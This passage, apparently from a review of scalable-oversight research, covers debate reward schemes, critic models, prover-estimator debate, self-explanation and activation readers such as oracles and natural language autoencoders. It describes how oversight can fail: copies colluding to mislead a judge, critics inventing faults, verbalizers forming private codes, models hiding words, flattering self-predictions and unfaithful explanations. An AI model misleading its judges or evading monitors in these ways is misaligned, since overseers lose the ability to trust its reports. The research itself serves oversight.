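Here *U* is the judge's payoff, as before, and the cost could include the time it takes to read the message. In the bankruptcy example, if costs are negligible and the judge's payoff is the log score, the rewards are:

| First copy reveals | Second copy reveals | First copy's reward | Second copy's reward |
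|---|---|---|---|
| The missed payment only | The extension | −0.05 | +0.09 |
| Both facts | Nothing | +0.04 | 0 |

When the judge valued each message on arrival, mentioning only the missed payment earned 0.31. Here it earns a negative reward, because the second copy gains by revealing the other fact, and the judge then sees that the first message did harm. The first copy does better by revealing both facts. The judge's final opinion takes the place of the outcome, so there is no need to wait to see whether the supplier goes bankrupt.

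The number of copies must not be fixed. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that the rewards aren't zero-sum, so a fixed group of copies could cooperate to mislead the judge and share the gains. The possibility that another copy will join and expose them should discourage this.

Their main theorem describes the equilibrium when every copy anticipates what later copies will do. The first copy sends an "inextensible" message, and the others send nothing. A message is inextensible if no later copy could add anything that would justify another message, or if every worthwhile addition has a worthwhile answer that makes the conversation inextensible again. The first message therefore has to survive every rebuttal. If several messages would survive, the first copy picks the one the judge values most on reading it.

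This is a useful guarantee against half-truths that are cheap to expose. It doesn't guarantee that the judge gets the most useful information, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show with an example of their own. To make it concrete, suppose a patient currently takes an old drug and could switch to a new one. The better drug is worth 1 to the patient and the other is worth 0. The model knows that the new drug is better, and three pieces of information bear on the choice:

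- A trial found that the new drug works better. This is cheap to explain.
- Many patients dropped out of the trial, which could account for the result. This is also cheap to explain.
- A long reanalysis shows that the dropouts made no difference. Explaining it properly would cost 100.

Ideally, the first copy would mention the trial and the others would send no messages. But after that first message, a second copy can earn almost 1 by mentioning the dropouts, because the patient then returns to the old drug and believes the second message prevented a mistake. A third copy could correct this by mentioning the reanalysis, but it would gain 1 and lose 100, so it sends nothing. In hindsight, the patient thinks the first message nearly caused a bad decision and values it at −1. The first copy predicts this and sends nothing either. The patient therefore stays on the old drug and never hears about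 the trial, even though the model has correctly identified the new drug as better and nobody has lied.

The same thing can happen whenever a doubt takes a sentence to raise and much longer to answer, which is common in medicine and science. In market making, the limit on conversation length has a similar effect, because Adv's correction can't help the judge if it doesn't fit.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the judge's loss can never exceed some measure of the cost of defending the correct information. That would be a strong guarantee when the truth is easy to defend. It would be of little use to the patient, who can lose at most 1, because defending the truth in the patient's case costs 100.

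## Replacing the proposer's self-defence with an independent critic

Debate limits a proposer's power to persuade by adding an opponent, but the opponent has to object even when the proposer is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests a variant called proposer-critic debate. One model answers the question, and a second model, the critic, may agree or disagree with the answer.

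An earlier experiment shows why that freedom might matter. In the "open debate" of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the proposer picked one of two answers and an opponent had to defend the other. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the proposer picked correctly 84% of the time, so the opponent usually had to argue for the wrong answer. The judges caught far more of the proposer's wrong answers than in open consultancy, where the proposer argues unopposed, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Overall accuracy was about the same with and without the opponent for the strongest judge, and lower with the opponent for weaker judges.

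That study covered nine tasks. Debate clearly beat a judge working alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, it gave a small advantage or none. The study suggested letting both debaters argue for the same answer, which is close to what the 2026 experiment did.

### What to pay a critic for

As a hypothetical example, suppose a critic concludes that an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and the judge upholds 90% of objections to wrong answers and 30% of objections to right ones. An objection then succeeds 42% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3).

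| The critic earns 1 if | Expected reward for objecting | Expected reward for agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| The judge rejects the answer (assigned opponent) | 0.42 | Not allowed |
| The judge upholds its objection (paid for faults) | 0.42 | 0 |
| Its stance matches the truth (paid for accuracy) | 0.20 | 0.80 |

An assigned opponent always objects, so the judge learns nothing from the mere fact that it objects. A critic rewarded for finding faults behaves the same way, even without an assigned side. Its incentive to persuade is the reverse of the proposer's, since its reward rises when the judge rejects the answer, whether or not the answer is bad. Only a critic rewarded for accuracy agrees with an answer that is probably right, so its disagreement is informative.

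Rewarding the critic for accuracy requires training questions with known answers. If developers use the judge's verdict instead, the critic benefits from persuading the judge to adopt its stance. If the judge accepts most answers, the critic can also score well by agreeing with every answer. An accuracy reward also depends only on the critic's stance, so the critic, like the forecasters who earned nothing extra for their reasons, has no direct incentive to explain that stance well.

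The known answers also have to be right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that, in an earlier experiment on a set of programming tasks called BigCodeBench, debate raised the judge's false positive rate to 90%, compared with 30% for a judge who saw only the answer. They blame the benchmark, because an automated review flagged problems in 57% of its 1,140 tasks, such as vague instructions and tests that failed valid programs.

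### Five pairings of debater and judge

For the main experiment, Elasky and colleagues used two harder sets of tasks with more reliable answers. The first was 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+. The second was ARC-AGI-2, which has 120 puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. In each pairing, a stronger model was both proposer and critic, and a weaker model was the judge. The judge received the whole problem and the proposed answer.

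The baseline was open consultancy, so no model had to defend an answer it had not chosen. The prompts told the critic that it could win by agreeing with a correct solution and would lose by disagreeing with one judged correct. These were only instructions, and no model was trained on the result.

The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for recognising right answers and another for recognising wrong ones. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 70%, but an F1 of 0.82 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.41. A judge that accepts 63 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the 30 wrong ones has an accuracy of 78% and a macro-F1 of 0.71. A judge that simply trusts the proposer therefore gets a low score.

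| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers | Right answers rejected, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0% |
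| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

In the three pairings that benefited from a critic, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted by the judge fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Because most answers were right, the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted) fell by more, from about 61% to 33% for the Qwen judge, 49% to 22% for Gemini and 70% to 47% for Opus.

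The Qwen gain depends on the judge's prompt. The original prompt contained several warnings to be sceptical, which seem to have led the judge to overrule correct proposers when there was no critic. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved, debate barely changed, and the gain fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat this as the better estimate, so they report a range of gains from 7 to 16 points.

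### One critique is enough

The researchers also tested versions without the speeches. For the first Qwen pairing, with the original prompt, the judge's scores were:

| What the judge sees | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.66 |
| The answer and the proposer's defence of it | 0.69 |
| The answer and one critique | 0.85 |
| The answer, the critique and two rounds of speeches from both sides | 0.83 |

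A single critique produced all of the gain. In the three pairings that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the speeches on 94% to 99% of questions. On the programming problems, stopping after the critique also cut the cost per question from about 6 cents to 2. The earlier study also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. Neither result rules out a benefit from longer debates in training.

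On the puzzles, the proposer's defence made the judge more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, as one would expect when a system argues for its own work. For Opus, right answers that the judge rejected fell from 21.0% of all answers to 2.5%, but wrong answers that it accepted rose from 16.0% to 27.7%.

A second advocate did not have the same effect as a critic. When two consultants independently answered each programming problem and defended their answers, the first Qwen judge did not improve significantly, and the smaller one did 5.6 points worse.

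### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check what the critic says.

In the pairings that didn't benefit, the critic had no real advantage over the judge. The critic was slightly worse for gpt-oss and only 0.7 points better for the smaller Qwen pairing. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone isn't enough for a pairing to benefit.

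The judges also differed in how often they checked claims for themselves. The researchers had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' correct verdicts for signs of independent checking, such as tracing the program or working out the rule for themselves. In the three successful pairings, the judges checked 91% to 100% of the time in full debates. The gpt-oss judge checked 82% of the time under consultancy but only 31% when a critic took part.

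Two cases illustrate the difference. One program was supposed to build a tree with a given number of nodes, *n*, whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total. The critic pointed out that the program accepted any total of at least *n*, although the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The Qwen judge tried a tree with three nodes, found that the total could not be below 5, and saw that the program would wrongly accept a request for 3. The critic also correctly warned that another program failed when the input was 0. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table that incorrectly showed the program treating 0 as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

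Both conditions failed together in the two unsuccessful pairings, so we can't tell from this experiment whether each matters separately. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, and nobody checked the AI reviewer's labels against human ones. The evidence for the critic's advantage is somewhat stronger, because the researchers varied that advantage directly. When they replaced the first Qwen judge with the model that played the debaters, consultancy improved and debate stayed about the same, so debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

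This result also leaves it unclear how much the judge contributes. In the successful pairings, judges who saw a critique ended up within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so someone who ignored the judge and followed the critic would have done about as well. A judge who checks the critic's claims becomes more valuable if training gives the critic an incentive to mislead, but the experiment used prompted models and could not test this. The experiment also covered only tasks with checkable answers. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will help with research proposals and other work that is hard to grade, but they present this as a hypothesis.

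### Critics that invent faults

A critic can fail by missing a real fault or by inventing one. In this experiment, missed faults were more common:

| Critic | Wrong answers it endorsed | Right answers it objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 22% | 1% |
| Opus 4.6, puzzles | 51% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 27% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, code | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 37% | 16% |

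Critics often missed faults because they accepted the proposer's framing of the problem. Invented faults were rarer on the puzzles, probably because a false rule has to fit several worked examples. A false account of what a program does is easier to believe if nobody runs the program. In one case, the critic traced a correct program but skipped a line that reduced a counter, so it concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the line it had skipped, the critic repeated the faulty trace.

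Critics invent more faults when their task is to find faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early critic trained at OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then ranked several critiques of each program. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had caught it. The critic learned from these rankings through RLHF.

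CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off by adding a bonus for each passage that a critique objected to. People who edited the critic's output often deleted some of its comments, and together they and the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone while inventing fewer.

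Most of CriticGPT's training programs contained a bug, but serious faults may be rare in ordinary use. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which describes 21 AI evaluators at the educational company MagicSchool, reports that when real failures are rare, a false alarm rate of only 1% can produce far more false alarms than true ones. If 10 answers in 10,000 are faulty and the critic catches all 10, it also raises about 100 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms are false. A judge who sees mostly false alarms may reasonably stop checking the critic's alarms, and would then miss the real faults it catches.

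The request for an explanation can itself produce false objections. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and faulty programs and asked whether each met its requirements. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked the model to explain and fix any fault it found. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the models rejected correct programs at these rates:

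| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o accepted no faulty programs, down from 4, but rejected 77 more correct ones. The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the request to describe a fault seems to have changed the verdict itself. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations of false rejections. Nearly half claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would expose it, and 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

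Critics in stronger systems still accept flawed answers and reject correct ones. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI agent for open mathematical problems that uses critics to review its proofs. On one problem, a critic that had seen the earlier exchanges accepted seven intermediate versions of an incomplete proof, while a fresh critic rejected all of them. This is some evidence for keeping the critic separate from the work that produced the answer. But on another problem, a critic accepted a proof that relied on an unsupported claim, and on a third, the critic rejected every version of a solution that human referees found correct apart from minor revisions.

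Adding more critics doesn't always solve the problem, and where a claim can be tested, running the test is better than asking for another opinion. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to refute the claim, agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw, but a single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. The paper also describes the burden that false reports put on people. The software project curl stopped offering rewards for reported flaws after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

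### Making a refuted argument cost more than it gains

Penalising a critic when someone refutes its objection can discourage it from inventing faults. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* works out how large the penalty needs to be. One model makes a proposal, and the two models then take turns to object to the previous statement or concede. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement defeats the previous one, assuming that nobody will refute the new one. A model earns 1 point for a convincing refutation, earns nothing for conceding, and loses 2 points if its own statement is refuted.

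In the essay's example, someone finds $100 and asks what to do with it. One model, the proposer, suggests buying a kitten. The other, the critic, objects that the person may soon move to a flat that bans pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for colleagues instead. This convinces the judge, so the critic gains 1 point and the proposer loses 2. The proposer then explains that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. This convinces the judge too, and the critic concedes. The objection has earned the critic 1 − 2 = −1 points, so the critic would have done better to concede at once.

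If an objection has probability *r* of being refuted, its expected reward is 1 − 2*r*, which is positive only when *r* is below one half. With a penalty of 1 point, the expected reward would be 1 − *r*. Even a false objection would then be worth trying, because the debate might end before anyone answered it. The larger penalty gives the critic a reason to stop when it has no sound objections left.

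No model has to lie in this game, whereas in ordinary debate the second player must look for a plausible case against a good answer. If developers had a tool to detect lying inside a model, they could therefore punish every lie without making the game unplayable. Giving rewards after each statement also suits myopic training, since a model needs to consider only the judge's reaction and the next reply.

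The scheme assumes that every misleading argument has a refutation that the judge will recognise. It also assumes that convincing but false refutations of honest arguments are hard to find. A commenter described how the scheme fails if they are easy to find. Suppose the proposer makes a bad suggestion and the critic sees the flaw. If the critic expects the proposer to find a plausible false reply more than half the time, pointing out the flaw loses points on average, so the critic concedes and the bad suggestion stands.

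The payoffs can also penalize an honest proposer. In the kitten example, the proposer ends with −1 even though its suggestion survived, because the judge briefly believed the objection. The essay acknowledges in a later note that it gives little reason to prefer these payoffs to the usual zero-sum ones. The remaining hope is that models will find true refutations more easily than false ones during training.

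### When nobody can locate the fault

A critic's task is harder when it can show that an argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake. Suppose a proposer claims that a very large number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but nobody can find its factors. The proposer divides the possible values of the smallest factor into four ranges and claims, for each range, that the factor isn't there. One of these claims must be false, but neither model can identify which.

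In a debate where the critic must choose one claim to challenge, it picks a true one three times out of four. If the proposer keeps dividing the chosen range the same way, the critic's chance of reaching the false claim after ten rounds is about one in a million. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has arisen naturally in debate experiments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a critic that doesn't need to find the mistake. They call the proposer the prover and the critic the estimator:

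1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover breaks the claim into a few parts. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false parts.
3. The prover picks one part and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That part becomes the new claim, and the process continues until the claim is small enough for a human to judge.

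The prover gets a higher reward if the estimator's first probability agrees with the prover's answer. In each later round, the prover says whether the estimator's probability for a claim was too high or too low compared with the probability implied by the estimator's estimates for the claim's parts. If the prover is right, it gains reward in proportion to the difference, and if it is wrong, it loses reward. In the last round, the human's judgement replaces the estimates for the parts. The estimator's reward is always the negative of the prover's.

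For the large number, the estimator can say that the main claim is certainly false and that each of the four parts is 75% likely to be true, which is consistent because exactly one part is false. Suppose a human could check any part the prover picked, and the prover said 75% was too low for one of them. It would gain 0.25 if that part were true and lose 0.75 if it were false, for an average of 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. The prover therefore gains nothing on average by hiding the mistake where nobody can find it.

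The guarantee has two sides. An honest prover with a suitable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against any estimator, where *d* is the number of times the argument is subdivided and ρ measures how fragile it is. Against any prover, some estimator that needs only moderately more computation can limit the average reward to

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + a small error

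A prover that often gives wrong answers therefore receives less reward than an honest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that when suitable arguments are almost always available, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly in equilibrium. The equilibrium depends on who moves first, as in the game between a prover and a verifier, but in this game the prover moves first.

In a suitable argument, the prover must be able to answer every question the argument could lead to. The argument must also be stable, meaning that if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps, all of which must be right, has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance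 of error at each step could make the conclusion worthless.

The estimator can defeat a fragile argument by casting slight doubt on every part, even if the argument is correct. The method therefore rejects some true claims, but it protects the judge from false ones even when the argument is fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and saving this kind of debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

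The practical obstacles are considerable. The limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts at each step. With four parts this is 4,096, but with ten it exceeds a billion. The proof that a good estimator exists relies on a procedure that nobody can run, because it requires the true answers. Training would therefore have to find the estimator another way. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also becomes very small. With a ρ of 4 and five subdivisions, it is 1/4,096.

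An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected it. The revised version, which appeared in July 2026, contains no experiments with language models. Even if the method works in practice, the judge sees only one small piece of the argument. That may be enough to train an honest proposer, but it doesn't explain to a person why the answer is right.

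## What a separate explainer cannot know, and separate rewards inside one model

Critics, translators and the arguers in market making work mainly from a written solution. That can be enough to explain whether the solution is good, but explaining why the proposer chose it may require information that the text doesn't contain.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of code in which randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B model misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. Any competent explainer can find this mistake by doing the arithmetic, but the cause is harder to see. The code called the function's two inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so it had been relying on the names instead of the arithmetic.

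A judge who can see that an answer is wrong doesn't need to know what caused it. The cause matters more when the judge cannot check the answer, or has to decide how far to trust the next one. For example, one medical AI might recommend a drug because the trials support it, while another might recommend the same drug in the same words because the patient's question hinted at it.

The proposer's written reasoning often leaves out such influences. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time.

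### How much better models explain themselves

Privileged access is the advantage a model has over other models in explaining its own behaviour. To measure it, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran experiments on a target model to establish facts about its workings, and then trained several explainers to predict the results. There were three tasks:

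- **Features.** A feature is a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If a pattern is strong on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".
- **Activation patching.** The researchers copied part of the model's internal state from one sentence to another, such as from "Rome is the capital of" to "Paris is the capital of". The explainer predicted whether the output would change, and to what.
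- **Input ablation.** The target answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, such as "Hint: B". The explainer predicted whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

The explainer received the relevant activations as input in the first two tasks, but only text in the third. With Qwen3-8B as the target, the explainers got the whole prediction right this often:

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Activation patching | Input ablation |
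|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The last row shows that models don't explain themselves well by default. About half of the hints changed Qwen's answer, but untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

For features, the target was Llama-3.1-8B. An AI judge compared each description with a reference description, and a second test measured how well descriptions of complete internal states predicted where those patterns would appear in new text. Both scores have a maximum of 100:

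| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Features | Complete internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (an earlier version) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the chat version) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the target on both tests, even though the researchers had first trained a component to convert the small model's activations into the larger model's format. Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, and Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

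Models closely related to the target, however, did about as well on features as the target itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument that privileged access is only an effect of similarity, because models predict similar models better and every model is most similar to itself. The paper still takes the evidence as a whole to show that models are better at modelling themselves than others.

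Under either reading, the result is encouraging for separating the two roles. Li, Guo and colleagues left the target unchanged and trained a copy of it, so their self-explainer was already a separate system with its own training signal. A developer could keep much of the information by starting the explainer from a copy of the proposer, but a copy is also more likely to share the proposer's mistakes.

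### Explanations that help an outsider predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations that ordinary models give to users. They reasoned that an explanation that reflects a model's real criteria should help an observer predict its answers to similar questions. Their measure is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

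If an observer predicts 70% of the answers correctly without the explanation and 80% with it, the NSG is 10/30, or 33%, because the explanation has removed a third of the errors. A misleading explanation gives a negative score.

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most pairs, the two cases differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. A model decided the first case and explained its decision, and five other models predicted its decision on the second. Across 18 models, the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

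To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
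| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The advantages come from unrounded figures.)

The advantage is consistent but small. An explanation from an unrelated model provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. For an observer who starts at 70% accuracy, even the GPT-5 advantage is only about 1.3 more correct predictions per 100. Some of the advantage may come from private reasoning that the model could consult when it wrote its explanation. The Gemma models had no such reasoning, and they had the smallest advantage.

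A model's account of itself can also be badly wrong. For the models that Mayne and colleagues analysed in detail, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A judge who saw only the first case would have had no reason to doubt the stated principle.

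These models also had no particular reason to hide their criteria, so the results don't show how faithful a model's explanations would be if training had rewarded it for persuasion.

### When an outsider does as well

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found no privileged access across a wider range of behaviour. They searched real user conversations for surprising responses, like Gemma's mistake about the code. An investigating AI then edited each prompt in several ways and measured whether the behaviour changed. This produced yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

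They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 questions about Qwen's behaviour, then did the same with questions about Llama's. In both cases, the outsider predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target did. Li, Guo and colleagues had found a gap of 25 percentage points between the same two models on hints. The results may differ because the predictors in the newer experiment read the target's full response, which gives an outsider more information. The hint task may also suit self-explanation unusually well.

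Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would misbehave or make mistakes in various situations, for example by abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 would be perfect:

| Information given | Model predicts its own behaviour | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
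| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, same model asked about AI agents in general |
| Record of the model's past behaviour | 0.19 | 0.28, outside analyst with the same record |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, same model asked about AI agents in general |

The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The models were forecasting behaviour without training for it, not explaining answers they had already given, but the result is still a reason to be wary of treating a proposer's self-description as inside information.

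Two further results suggest that the information an explainer has matters more than which model it is. In *The Quine Test* (2026), descriptions of a model based on its recorded choices scored 0.852 for fidelity when the model wrote them and 0.846 when an observer did. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models had seemed to report on their own internal states. Simple classifiers given only the input text did about as well or better, so the models could have inferred the answers without introspection. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also reports that models predict their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their output is) no better than that of other models.

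The disadvantage of using a separate explainer therefore depends on what the judge wants to know. An unrelated explainer is clearly worse at answering detailed questions about the proposer's internal workings. It is only slightly worse at predicting the proposer's behaviour, and may be no worse if developers let it study a record of that behaviour or test what happens when the prompt changes.

### Explainers that read activations

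A separate explainer can also read the proposer's internal states directly. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues' *Activation Oracles* (2025), a language model, the oracle, receives another model's activations alongside an ordinary question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The researchers add the activations to the oracle's internal states at the positions of placeholder symbols in the prompt.

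Each oracle trained on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about a model's hidden instructions, classification tasks, and predicting the words before or after the point where the activations came from. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The oracle learns to give the known answer, so its training doesn't depend on whether anyone accepts the proposer's solution.

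The researchers then tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information. In one test, each model had learned to give hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Oracles often guess wrong, though. Their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty, so they tend to answer even when they have little evidence.

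A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need known answers. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description. With *h* as the original activation and *ĥ* as the reconstruction, the verbalizer's reward is

reward = −(mean squared difference between *h* and *ĥ*)

This reward doesn't depend on any judge's opinion. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers commonly use NLAs to audit models before release. For instance, while training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's researchers found cases where the model appeared to be thinking about how a grader would score it, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading.

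A description can allow accurate reconstruction without being informative or true. The verbalizer could repeat the text the model was reading. The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop what *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) calls a private code, wording that only the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer can interpret. Replacing that reconstructor with an independent one exposes the code.

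Bazzani and Mossing found that NLAs became better at revealing some kinds of information early in training and then got worse, even as reconstruction kept improving. This happened with information about how a model did mental arithmetic and about its estimate of when a book was written. The NLAs' descriptions also contain many false claims. Adding a reward for true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but applying it throughout training made them vague.

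Another objection is that an activation reader's answers may reflect only the input text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested a trained reader on questions such as which currency a country uses. When Llama was both the reader and the model being read, the reader was right 64% of the time on average. Llama also scored 64% when it saw only the text. When Ministral filled both roles, it scored 61% from activations and 68% from the text alone.

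When the reader model had knowledge that the target model lacked, it often used that knowledge to make up answers. Reading across model families mostly failed. Accuracy on currencies was 79% when a Llama reader used Llama's activations and 0% when a Ministral reader used them. It is therefore hard to use an activation reader from a family unrelated to the target's.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows that activation readers can pick up information that isn't in the text. It applied the same verbalizer to three versions of a model, each trained to hide a different word. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each version, even though the prompt was the same.

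### Finding secrets and finding reasons

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether these tools could explain ordinary behaviour. They asked three strong models whether a particular edit to a prompt would change Gemma's response, first from the conversation alone and then with help from a tool. Besides an oracle and an NLA, they tried a sparse autoencoder, which lists the features active at each point in the text. The score is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5:

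| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two clearly hurt Gemini. In one case, a user asked about goals on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". Gemma had copied that name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and the predictor gave this right answer before it saw the NLA's descriptions. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and the predictor then concluded that Gemma had picked xqc because he was famous.

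According to the researchers, a hidden word stands out because nothing in the conversation accounts for it, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The judge needs the connection between the cause and the behaviour, but the NLA stated it for only 0.6% of the edits that changed Gemma's behaviour.

Activation readers therefore look more useful for discovering that a proposer is hiding something than for explaining why it chose a solution. The test was limited because the predictors could read activations but not alter them to see what happened, and because it covered only behaviour that a change to the prompt could explain.

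### Confessions

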